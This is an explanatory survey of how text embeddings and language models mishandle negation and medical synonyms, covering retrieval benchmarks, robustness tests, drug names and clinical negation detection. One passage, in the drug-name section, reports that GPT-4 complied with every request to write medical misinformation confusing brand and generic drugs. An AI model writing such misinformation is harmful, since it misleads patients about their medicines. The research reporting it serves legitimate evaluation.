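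Medical synonyms often differ in length as well, which lowers the score further. With unrelated word vectors, "The patient has shortness of breath" scores 0.83 against "The patient denies shortness of breath" but only 0.61 against "The patient has dyspnea". Negation also changes the score less in longer texts. Adding one "not" to a 200-word note with no repeated words would leave its similarity to the original at 0.998.

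### Medical sentences in real models

Real embeddings show the same pattern. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, trained several kinds of embedding model on 1.7 million biomedical articles. One of them, sent2vec, averages the vectors of words and short phrases, much like the simple model above. With sent2vec, 13 pairs in which one sentence negated the other had an average similarity of 0.967, and seven pairs that differed by an antonym averaged 0.983. Eleven pairs that experts rated highly similar averaged only 0.706.

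All six models gave the contradictory pairs higher similarity scores than the near-paraphrases, although the difference was less than 0.01 for two of them. The sets are so small that one unusual pair could noticeably shift an average, so the researchers ran no significance test.

The comparison also mixes differences in meaning with differences in word overlap. The researchers made the contradictory pairs by hand from benchmark sentences, so the two sentences in each pair presumably shared nearly all their words, while the near-paraphrases were worded more freely. In the simple model, adding one word to a sentence of 14 or 15 words gives a similarity of about 0.967, so word overlap alone could explain the result. On the full benchmark of 100 pairs, sent2vec's scores correlated at 0.798 with the experts' ratings. A model can therefore score well on an ordinary similarity test and still fail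 on negation.

A newer medical model did no better on a few short phrases. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) compared three embedding models for scoring free-text answers that language models had extracted from pathology and radiology reports. The table shows some of the example pairs they used.

| Pair | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical EmbeddingGemma |
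|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tumour / No evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Leukaemia / Leukemia | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The researchers chose the medical model because it was the best at recognising synonyms and abbreviations. But it scored "Evidence of tumour" as closer to its opposite than "leukaemia" was to its American spelling. A language model that dropped the "no" from a report would have received 0.96 out of 1 for that answer. The researchers therefore recommend fixed categories, such as yes and no, wherever negation matters. Any tool that uses similarity scores to choose clinical synonyms has the same weakness.

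The medical model gave nearly every pair a high score, even one naming two different parts of the body, so its 0.96 isn't directly comparable with MiniLM's 0.80. It is more useful to compare pairs within one column. The negated pairs mostly scored higher than the synonyms, though MPNet scored the diabetes pair below the heart attack pair.

### What modern training adds

Modern embedding models pass a sentence through layers of attention before combining its tokens into one vector. "Not" can therefore change the vectors of the words around it, and two sentences with the same words in a different order need not have a similarity score of 1. Developers usually train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes those of other texts away. Most of the other texts are about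 different topics, so a model can do well in training by recognising topics and has little need to separate a claim from its opposite.

*It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced SemAntoNeg, a test built from film and television subtitles. In one item, a model has to choose which of "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent" is closest in meaning to "I'm guilty". Only the last is a paraphrase, but it has the least word overlap with the original. A model that only measured word overlap would get every item wrong, whereas random guessing would score 33.3%.

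The researchers tested 114 models on the 3,152 items in SemAntoNeg. The most downloaded one, a general-purpose MiniLM model, scored 1.9%, about what a word counter would score. The best, a RoBERTa model trained on natural language inference, scored 93.6%. Inference data include many pairs that share a topic but contradict each other, which general training data mostly lack. However, a large BERT model trained on inference that scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg scored only 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where the best specialised models exceeded 90%.

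#### Which edits fool the models

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compares negation with other edits. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one part of the graph and turns the result back into text. The researchers tested 29 embedding models on the altered sentences. A model made an error if it scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it scored a true paraphrase. The table shows how often this happened, with invented examples based on "The old drug relieved the pain."

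| Edit | Example | Model fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The new drug relieved the pain. | 30.96% |
| Negation | The old drug did not relieve the pain. | 29.17% |
| Role swap | The pain relieved the old drug. | 20.84% |
| Removed detail | The drug relieved the pain. | 10.33% |
| More general word (hypernym) | The old substance relieved the pain. | 8.69% |

Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them, so bad labels can't explain these results.

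The role-swap figure shows that modern training helps. A model that ignored word order would give a pure role swap a perfect similarity score and fail every time. But Li and colleagues' program swaps any two parts of the graph and sometimes also rewords the sentence, so its swaps may be easier to detect than "The doctor called the nurse".

The last two figures are less reliable. Li and colleagues kept an altered sentence only if an NLI model gave a probability above 90% that it contradicted the original. "The drug relieved the pain" follows from the original, so the filter should reject it. The sentences that passed were probably unusual cases where removing a detail or using a more general word happened to produce a contradiction. Li and colleagues suggest that hypernyms cause the fewest model errors because they change the meaning more subtly, but a subtler change should be harder to detect.

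The choice of paraphrase affects the results at least as much as the edit does. The models' combined scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 when the paraphrases reused most of the original words, and from 0.34 to 0.80 when ChatGPT wrote freer paraphrases. Models more often rate a negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase is when the paraphrase uses different words.

### Bringing out the negation in an embedding

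Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested universal embedding models, which developers build for many tasks. In one example, people had rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning. Most of the models gave the first sentence a higher similarity score with its own negation than with this paraphrase, 0.94 against 0.82 for one model.

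Across a larger set of close paraphrases, the universal models scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the negation 77% of the time. When people had rated two sentences as only roughly equivalent, the paraphrase and the negation each scored higher about equally often. Whether scoring the negation higher is a mistake depends on the task. The rating scale behind this dataset mainly measures shared topics and details, and a negated sentence shares nearly all of those. Someone collecting every record about pneumonia may want the ones that rule it out, but someone counting cases doesn't.

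Cao's remedy leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the positions in the embedding that respond to negation. A later title of the paper calls it a semantic adapter. It needs training triples, each made up of a text $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negation $N$. Position $k$ contributes

$$v_k = \frac{T_k P_k}{\|T\|\|P\|} - \frac{T_k N_k}{\|T\|\|N\|}$$

to the paraphrase's lead over the negation. Averaging $v_k$ over the triples and dividing by the largest average gives $\bar{v}_k$, and the weight of the position is

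$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar{v}_k}}{\sum_j e^{a \bar{v}_j}}$$

The method multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight before computing the cosine. The setting $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour negation.

In an invented example, an embedding has three positions. The first two record the topic, and the third records whether the sentence is negated. The text is $T = (4, 2, 1)$, its paraphrase is $P = (2, 4, 1)$ and its negation is $N = (4, 2, -1)$. The text has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with its paraphrase and 0.90 with its negation. If the averages over many triples are −1, −1 and 1, and $a = 1$, the third position gets about 7.4 times the weight of each of the others. The similarity then rises to 0.95 for the paraphrase and falls to −0.46 for the negation.

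Real embeddings have no position that records only negation, and reweighting them brings smaller gains. On simple negations, the average accuracy of the eight universal models rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. Weights learned from simple negations helped little on SemAntoNeg, raising accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. Weights learned from 200 of SemAntoNeg's own examples raised it from 59.2% to 73.7%, and using 1,000 examples added only another 1.4 points. SemAntoNeg has no similarity ratings, so it is unknown whether this larger gain also lowers the correlation with human ratings. Cao suggests using the weights only for tasks that involve negation, which requires knowing in advance which tasks those are.

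The method assumes that the information is already in the embedding but that cosine similarity obscures it. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) supports this for the related attributes of emotion and subjectivity, which simple classifiers could predict well from embeddings even though cosine similarity barely reflected them. The paper also tested a stronger correction, replacing the embeddings with short ones trained only on whether a text was positive or negative. This lowered scores on a standard similarity test by 38 to 41 points. Joining the short embeddings to the original ones reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points.

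### Searching for what is not the case

A search engine usually computes its documents' embeddings before any query arrives, so each embedding has to record a "not" before it is clear whether any query will depend on it. Many engines then use a reranker, which reads the query together with each of the top results and reorders them. The reranker can check whether a "no" in the passage matters to the question.

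*NevIR* (2023) introduced a test of whether search methods handle negation. Each item has two passages that differ only in a negation and two queries, one for each passage. The method has to rank the right passage first for both queries, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models.

| Method | How it compares texts | Both queries right |
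|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts matching words | 2.0% |
| MPNet | One embedding per text | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One embedding per text | 22.6% |
| GritLM 7B | One embedding per text | 39.0% |
| BGE reranker v2-m3 | Reads query and passage together | 43.5% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Reads query and passage together | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Reads the query and both passages | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reads the query and both passages | 77.3% |

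Scores far below 25% mean that a method tends to prefer the same passage for both queries, so it gets one query right and the other wrong and fails the item. People get all the items right.

Reranking still accounts for most of the improvement in more recent tests. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed the NevIR passages among other search results, as a real search engine would. A combination of two embedding methods and word matching got both queries right for 10.8% of the pairs. Reranking the top 20 results raised this to 43.4% with BGE and 59.0% with Qwen3 14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4.

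Qwen3, the better reranker, was much slower than BGE. On one graphics card, BGE scored all its inputs in about six minutes, while Qwen3's reranking took about six and a half hours, though the two runs covered slightly different work. In 27% of the queries, Qwen3 gave both passages the same grade, usually the highest, so the original search order determined their ranking. These ties accounted for 61% of its remaining errors.

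A good score on such pairs doesn't guarantee useful search results either. Bian and colleagues also trained a ranker only to prefer the right passage in each pair. It ranked the right passage above the other for 56.6% of the queries, up from 52.3% with the original search order. But the right passage's average rank fell from 4 to 92.

Newer embedding models still have this problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents to support the opposite claim. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count returned to normal after an infection to say that it often stayed high. For edits that changed less than 2% of a document, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher 58% of the time and a current Jina model 56%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25, a standard word-matching formula, scored the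 original higher 84% of the time.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. It does separate them more consistently, but it can do so without understanding them. BM25 scores a document by its length and the query words it contains, so an edit that removes a matching word or adds a new one lowers the score regardless of how it changes the meaning. Both versions also address the query's topic, so always preferring the original isn't the right answer. That preference fails when a query asks for the other version, as TF-IDF's 2% on NevIR shows.

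Word matching can still be useful as a first step. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find published evidence that contradicts a medical claim. It used BM25 to fetch 1,000 documents, kept the sentences that matched one of 23 negation patterns, and passed those to an NLI model trained on MedNLI. On a test collection of scientific claims, it scored 0.750 for finding contradictions, where 1 means the right document always came first. An elaborate embedding-based method scored 0.023. The two systems differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to BM25 alone. The patterns also miss contradictions that contain no negation, such as a trial in which a drug raised mortality when the claim is that it lowers it.

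Training the embedding model on negated pairs helps with negation but can damage ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one embedding model's NevIR score from 11.1% to 50.1% this way, but its ranking score on ordinary web questions, on the same scale as Sahoo and colleagues' figures, fell to 0.06. The version of the model that did best on both tests together scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on web questions. The training also did not transfer to queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?". Of the four kinds of model they trained, only one, which reads the query and passage together, generalized from one kind of negation to the other.

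For queries like the one about tulips, *E-SENS* (2026) proposes splitting the query in two. The engine searches for the wanted part, then scores the results against the excluded part and ranks those that match it lower. This method takes extra computation and relies on splitting the query correctly. It also penalises documents that mention the excluded thing only in passing. A search for painkillers other than ibuprofen could push down a good page about paracetamol because one sentence compares the two.

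## Synonym replacement in medical sentences

A model that understands medical language should give the same answer whether a question uses "dyspnea" or "shortness of breath". Testing this at scale takes thousands of altered questions, so most testers use software to find and replace the medical terms. That software often picks replacements by cosine similarity, which can rank an opposite above a true synonym. If it inserts the wrong word, a model that correctly changes its answer will look unstable.

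### How the software picks a replacement

Alkaeed's June 2026 paper describes a typical procedure:

1. Find the medical terms in the question, using medical word lists and language models trained on biomedical text.
2. For each term $t$, fetch a set $S$ of candidate synonyms. Alkaeed uses BioSyn, a program that matches a medical term to other names for it.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the term and each candidate.
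4. Replace the term with the candidate that scores highest:

$$B(t) = \arg\max_{s \in S} \cos(t, s)$$

The last step always replaces the term, even if none of the candidates means the same thing. That is probably how "auscultation" became "stethoscope". The replacement turns "Auscultation was normal", a statement about a patient's chest, into "Stethoscope was normal", a statement about equipment.

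The table shows how the ranking can go wrong even when the right synonym is among the candidates. The scores are invented, but the embedding models in the previous section often scored opposites above synonyms too.

| Term | Right synonym | Score | Wrong candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotension | Low blood pressure | 0.72 | Hypertension | 0.90 |
| Unstable angina | Preinfarction angina | 0.78 | Stable angina | 0.93 |
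| Auscultation | Listening to the chest | 0.65 | Stethoscope | 0.81 |

Stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with effort, while unstable angina can come on at rest and is an emergency. Here, requiring a minimum score of 0.8 to prevent such errors would remove all three right answers and keep all three wrong ones.

The software can also make mistakes before the ranking. If it marks only "angina" in "unstable angina" and replaces it with "chest pain", the result is "unstable chest pain", which isn't a diagnosis. Abbreviations are another source of errors, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. Long questions are more likely to contain an error because they have more terms to replace. If each replacement is right 90% of the time, a question with five medical terms has all five right only 59% of the time.

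### Looking up the concept instead

It is safer to accept a replacement only if a medical vocabulary lists both terms as names for the same concept. The usual source is the Metathesaurus of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine first released in 1990. According to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026), it combines more than 180 vocabularies, including the ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes and the drug list RxNorm, and preserves each one's definitions.

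*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of whether models defer to patients' beliefs about their illness, uses UMLS to decide whether two diagnoses are the same. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share a concept, so they match. The researchers accept a link between a name and a concept only if the linking software's confidence is above 0.85, because lower-confidence links may point to a broader or different concept.

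UMLS doesn't cover every name, however. It was enough to resolve 81–92% of one set of comparisons for all but one model, but only 31–80% in a dataset with more specific disease names. The researchers used an embedding model for the rest, but only as a fallback because it places some related diseases very close together.

A vocabulary can also supply deliberately wrong replacements. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a program that labels medical articles by type, such as "randomised controlled trial". One edit replaced "colorectal cancer" with "large intestine cancer", which is the same concept. Another replaced it with "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV", a different disease. The correct label stays the same in both cases, because a case-control study of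 bladder cancer is still a case-control study. The second edit would change the answer to a question about treatment, so whether an edit is harmless depends on the task.

Replacing terms with synonyms hurt the program less than replacing them with other concepts. In the harshest test, the researchers replaced every eligible term with another concept and then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. The program's F1 score fell from 0.668 to 0.573, and it missed 25% of the labels it had previously got right. It had apparently learned to link certain topics with certain kinds of study, though the random edits may also have removed useful words such as "prospective". Hiding the medical terms in half of the training articles reduced that share to 21% without lowering the F1 score on unedited articles.

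### Synonyms compared with reordered questions

Alkaeed used the similarity procedure on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The paper concludes that models usually handle replaced words but often fail when the sentences are reordered. The table shows the "response rate", which the paper defines as the share of valid responses.

| Model | Original | Synonyms | "Syntactic" edits |
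|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

Synonym replacement lowered the rate by about 2 to 3 points, and the other edits lowered it by about 5 to 6. This difference is small for 100 questions, and it doesn't isolate the effect of word order, because the "syntactic" procedure also replaces each medical term with its closest neighbour and changes the sentence structure only as an optional last step. The extra errors could come from a second round of bad replacements.

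It is unclear whether a valid response also has to be correct. The paper's conclusion separately reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% under the syntactic edits, which would be surprisingly high for these models. Llama 3 70B answered only 76.6% of unaltered questions correctly in another test that drew on MedMCQA. It is also unclear how ClinicalBERT and BioBERT produced their answers, because both are relatives of BERT built to fill in missing words rather than write replies, and Alkaeed used them without further training.

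Two of the study's other scores measure text similarity, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can miss a changed negation, date or disease stage.

### Ten rewordings of each question

A May 2026 study by Alkaeed and colleagues took more care over the rewordings. It used 100 questions from each of two medical question sets, DiagnosisQA and MedQA, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in ten ways. These included expanding or shortening abbreviations, switching between clinical and everyday language, changing active sentences to passive, and asking the question in a different form.

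Two language models rejected 23 of the rewordings that passed the NLI filter. The clinician who reviewed them restored eight, leaving 1,761 of the 2,000.

The researchers then tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using two main measures. For a question $p$ with a set $V(p)$ of accepted rewordings, the first is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer $M$:

$$\text{MVS}(p) = \frac{1}{|V(p)|} \sum_{p' \in V(p)} [M(p) \ne M(p')]$$

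The other measure, worst-case instability (WCI), is the percentage of questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. Suppose a model answers B to a question and to seven of its nine rewordings, but D to the other two. Its MVS for that question is 2/9, or 22%. The question counts towards WCI if B or D is correct, but not if both are wrong.

The table compares four general models with medical models of the same family and size.

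| Model | MVS, DiagnosisQA | WCI, DiagnosisQA | MVS, MedQA | WCI, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 30% | 7% | 18% |
| MedQwen2.5 7B | 10% | 30% | 13% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 28% | 15% | 27% |
| BioMistral 7B | 14% | 34% | 14% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 20% | 12% | 26% |
| MedLLaMA3 8B | 9% | 24% | 16% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10% | 28% | 12% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B Biomedical | 9% | 18% | 15% | 37% |

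Medical training didn't reliably make models more stable. The researchers compared seven pairs of medical and general models on both question sets, and the difference in MVS was statistically significant in only one of the 14 comparisons. In that one, the medical model, MedQwen2.5 7B, was less stable on MedQA. But the researchers didn't correct for running many tests. With 14 independent tests and no real differences, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result, so the data don't show that medical training harms stability either.

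Stability also does not imply knowledge, because a model that is wrong in every wording counts as perfectly stable. Qwen3 8B Biomedical was the most accurate model on MedQA (72%) but had the highest WCI. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest WCI (15%) and got only 29% of the original questions right.

A model's confidence was a poor guide to its reliability. Mistral 7B gave its MedQA answers an average probability of 91% but got only 38% right, and models often stayed about as confident when a rewording changed their answer.

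Some of the instability arose because the researchers stored each model's parameters in a compressed, less precise form to save memory. When they reran eight models without compression, Llama 3.1 8B's WCI on DiagnosisQA fell from 20% to 12%. Most other changes were smaller, but many were as large as the gaps between general and medical models.

All 16 models are small and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so the results can't show how stable the strongest current models are.

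#### Which rewordings matter most

Asking the question in a different form changed the most answers. Translating clinical language into everyday language also changed many, especially on MedQA, while abbreviations and passive sentences changed few.

*PSF-Med* found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about medical images. Replacing one term with another, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", was the rewording least likely to change a model's answer. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" was among the most likely to. Some of those changed answers may be reasonable, because the two questions aren't quite the same. An X-ray can show a possible sign of a condition the patient doesn't have.

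The two studies seem to disagree about everyday language, but they tested different amounts of it. "Collapsed lung" replaces one clinical term with an exact equivalent. Rewriting a whole case in a patient's words replaces many terms, and some clinical terms have no exact everyday equivalent.

*PSF-Med* also tested newer general models on the 500 questions on which answers had changed most often. GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 19.3% of rewordings and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 22.8%. Rates on ordinary questions would presumably be lower.

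Patients often include their own expectations in a question. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) built 11,776 questions from 368 treatment-condition pairs, in matched positive and negative versions that end by asking whether the treatment is "safe right?" or "dangerous right?". Alkaeed and colleagues cite it as showing that the framing can produce contradictory answers even when the model is given the same evidence. This differs from failing to recognise a synonym, because the model identifies what the patient is asking about but leans towards the answer the patient seems to expect.

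### Brand and generic drug names

Drug names are the clearest example of medical synonyms, because a brand name and its generic name refer to the same active ingredient. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, used RxNorm to match 2,271 generic drugs to 6,961 brands, which experts reduced to one brand per drug. The researchers replaced generic names with brand names in exam questions, and two physicians removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

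Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and by 1% to 10% depending on the model. Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match over 97% of the brand names to their generic names when asked directly, but they didn't always use this equivalence when answering a longer question.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the exam questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the questions and found matches for 99% of the MedQA test set and 34% of MedMCQA's. But changing names lowered scores more on MedMCQA, the opposite of what we would expect if memorised wording caused the drop. A model that has memorised a whole question may still recognise it with one name changed, but then memorisation would make the drop smaller.

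A simpler explanation is that the models had more training on generic drug names. Gallifant and colleagues found that generic names were more common than brand names in both the exam questions and several large collections of training text.

Generic drug names also contain clues to a drug's class. Drugs ending in "-cillin" are penicillin-type antibiotics, and drugs ending in "-olol" slow the heart. Atenolol has such an ending, but its brand name, Tenormin, doesn't. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on these endings by making up drug names such as "dimicillin". Models often described the invented drugs as real members of the class their endings suggested.

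They then replaced parts of 653 real drug names with made-up syllables. On a multiple-choice question about what each drug is, OLMo 3 7B relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and on the whole name for 115. For 384 drugs, it did no better with the real name than with a nonsense name, choosing the right definition 24% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If a model recognizes a drug only by its name's ending, substituting a brand name would remove its only clue. Neither study tested this directly.

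*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a later paper from Gallifant and colleagues' group, tested whether models would act on their knowledge of drug names. The researchers asked models to write misinformation that treated a brand-name drug and its generic version as different drugs. GPT-4 complied with all 50 requests, while Llama 3 70B refused 21. When the prompt said refusing was allowed, GPT-4 refused 32.

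These are all older models, and nobody seems to have repeated the original name swaps with the leading models of 2026.

### Attacks on biomedical classifiers

Earlier studies found much larger drops because they searched for edits that would make a model fail. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) attacked four existing BERT variants trained on biomedical or clinical text, using five tasks that included medical inference on MedNLI. On average, attacks that replaced words lowered scores by 18.9 points, and attacks that misspelled them by 21.0.

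The word replacements came from embeddings trained on medical articles, with further similarity checks, so they have the weaknesses described above. In one of the paper's examples, for example, the premise reports heart test results that suggest a heart attack, and the hypothesis says that the patient "has an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. Replacing "acute" with "severe" changed the model's answer from entailment to neutral. Moradi and Samwald count this as a failure, but "acute" means recent or sudden. Nothing in the premise shows that the heart attack was severe, so "neutral" is probably right.

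*Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) reported similar results for BERT-based models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 30.8% on average, and two kinds of spelling error lowered them by 34.3% and 43.1%. These are percentages of the original score, so they aren't comparable with Moradi and Samwald's results, which are in points.

Training on altered text can help. When Moradi and Samwald added attacked examples to the training data, scores rose by 11.3 points on average on attacked text and by 2.4 on ordinary text. But if some of the altered examples have the wrong label, training also teaches the model to ignore real differences, such as the one between "acute" and "severe".

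*RetiJev* (2026) shows the benefit of training on reworded text, using paraphrased notes instead of attacks. A small model trained to grade eye disease got 99.6% of questions right when the notes followed the format of its training data, but only 83.0% when a language model had paraphrased them. Paraphrases by a different language model lowered the score to 78.1%. The small model had learned to depend on the wording of its training notes, which a test using only the original format would have missed. After training with one paraphrase of each case, it scored 99.5% and 97.4% on the two kinds of paraphrase. A model with 27 billion parameters and no training for the task scored between 83% and 87% on all three kinds of note.

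### Typing errors, homophones and missing words

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They added typing errors to texts, replaced words with homophones (words that sound alike, such as "disease" and "decease") and deleted words. Three models then identified the emotion in tweets and the type of disease in medical abstracts, and two of them also answered questions about patient notes. Performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 test conditions.

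"Stable" here includes any fall of less than 5%. The 270 conditions come from 72 separate combinations of model, task, type of damage and amount of damage, each of which the researchers scored in three or four ways. Counting each combination once gives nearly the same share, with 40 of 72 stable or improved. The table divides these by type of damage.

| Damage | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than half |
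|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Misspellings and word deletions test something different from synonym replacement. A model reading "diabtes" has to recover the intended word from its spelling and context, whereas synonym replacement tests whether it can recognize that two correctly spelled words mean the same thing. A model could be very good at reading misspelled text and still fail to connect "dyspnea" with shortness of breath. Deleting a word tests neither skill, because the missing word may be the one the answer depends on. If an edit deletes "no" from "no fracture", a model that reports a fracture has read the remaining text correctly.

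Spelling errors are risky because they can produce another real word. "Ileum" (part of the small intestine) and "ilium" (part of the hip bone) sound the same, and one error can turn "hypotension" into something closer to "hypertension".

An improved score can also be misleading. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm, meaning a tumour. When the researchers damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label because it could no longer detect that the abstract was about cancer.

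Joshi and colleagues measured average performance, which can stay the same even when individual answers change, so their results don't contradict the instability in the May study. For example, in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing questions about images of tissue samples had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four models, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers.

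## Negation and contradiction in clinical records and trial reports

Hospital software searches patients' notes to count cases, find candidates for trials and warn doctors about urgent findings. All of these uses go wrong if the software reads "no fracture" as a fracture. Such negations are very common because doctors write down what they have ruled out. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (Van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that more than half of the medical terms in some kinds of clinical text are negated.

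### The NegEx rule

NegEx, the best-known tool for finding negated terms, uses a list of trigger phrases, such as "no evidence of", rather than machine learning. It marks a medical term as negated if the term comes within a set number of words of a trigger. By default, its successor, ConText, extends a trigger's reach to the end of the sentence unless a stop word such as "but" comes first. Some triggers apply to the words after them and others to the words before them, as in "fracture was ruled out". ConText also ignores listed phrases such as "not only", which contain a trigger but don't negate anything.

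In the sentence "No evidence of pneumothorax, pleural effusion or focal consolidation, but the rib fracture persists," the first three findings are air around the lung, fluid around the lung and a solid-looking patch of lung. The table shows the results that different versions of the rule would give for this sentence.

| Finding | Correct reading | Window of five words | Rest of the sentence | Rest of the sentence, stopping at "but" |
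|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Pleural effusion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Consolidation | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Rib fracture | Present | Present | Absent | Present |

"Consolidation" is the sixth word after the trigger, so a five-word window misses it. A longer window would include it but would also mark the fracture as negated, unless the rule has a stop word that ends the window early.

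The last version gets everything right only because the radiologist wrote "but". Van Es and colleagues found notes with no such word, such as "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg", where the patient has the abrasion. In "no further investigation of weight loss", the negation applies to the investigation, and the patient has lost weight. A doctor who orders a scan "to rule out osteopenia" (low bone density) hasn't ruled it out yet. The full stop in "no evid. for aneurysm" can make the software split the sentence in two and separate the trigger from the term. Some doctors write a minus sign after a symptom, and others use phrases that aren't on the list, such as "argues against".

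Van Es and colleagues compared a Dutch version of ConText with RobBERT, a Dutch relative of BERT that they trained on labelled records. The test had 12,419 medical terms from 5,365 records, including 1,748 negated terms. The table shows the F1 scores for finding the negated terms.

| Type of record | Rules | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| Discharge letters | 0.906 | 0.963 |
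| Specialists' letters | 0.823 | 0.911 |
| General practitioners' notes | 0.732 | 0.931 |
| All records | 0.857 | 0.944 |

The rules did nearly as well as RobBERT on radiology reports, presumably because radiologists reuse a small set of stock phrases. They did much worse on general practitioners' notes, where about a third of the terms they marked as negated were not. These errors are more dangerous than missed negations because they hide symptoms the patient has. Still, the rules need no labelled records, and anyone can read and correct them.

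### Language models on radiology reports

A large language model can do the same job from written instructions and a few examples. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 6,000 English-language reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. When words such as "fracture" and "dissection" appear, the hospital's software highlights them or sends a pager message. The researchers cite false alarm rates of up to 40%.

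The researchers asked each model to delete the negated parts of a report and leave the rest unchanged. They then checked whether each of 12 alert words remained when it should have. Three large models received ten examples in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers trained small BERT-type models on up to 4,200 human-labelled reports. They also tried distillation, in which a large model labels the reports and a small one learns from those labels.

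| Model | Source of training labels or examples | F1 | Full-sentence negations found | Shorthand negations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | People, 4,200 reports | 0.985 | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.974 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.957 | 97.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 10 examples in the prompt | 0.950 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
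| ALBERT | GPT-5.3 Chat, 4,200 reports | 0.972 | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| BERT | GPT-5.3 Chat, 4,200 reports | 0.949 | 99.0% | 66.1% |

All of these systems handled phrases like "no evidence of dissection" well, but they differed more on shorthand such as "(–) Metastasis" or "Dense MCA sign: No". BERT found nearly all of these when trained on human labels, but only two thirds when trained on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, which itself found 97%.

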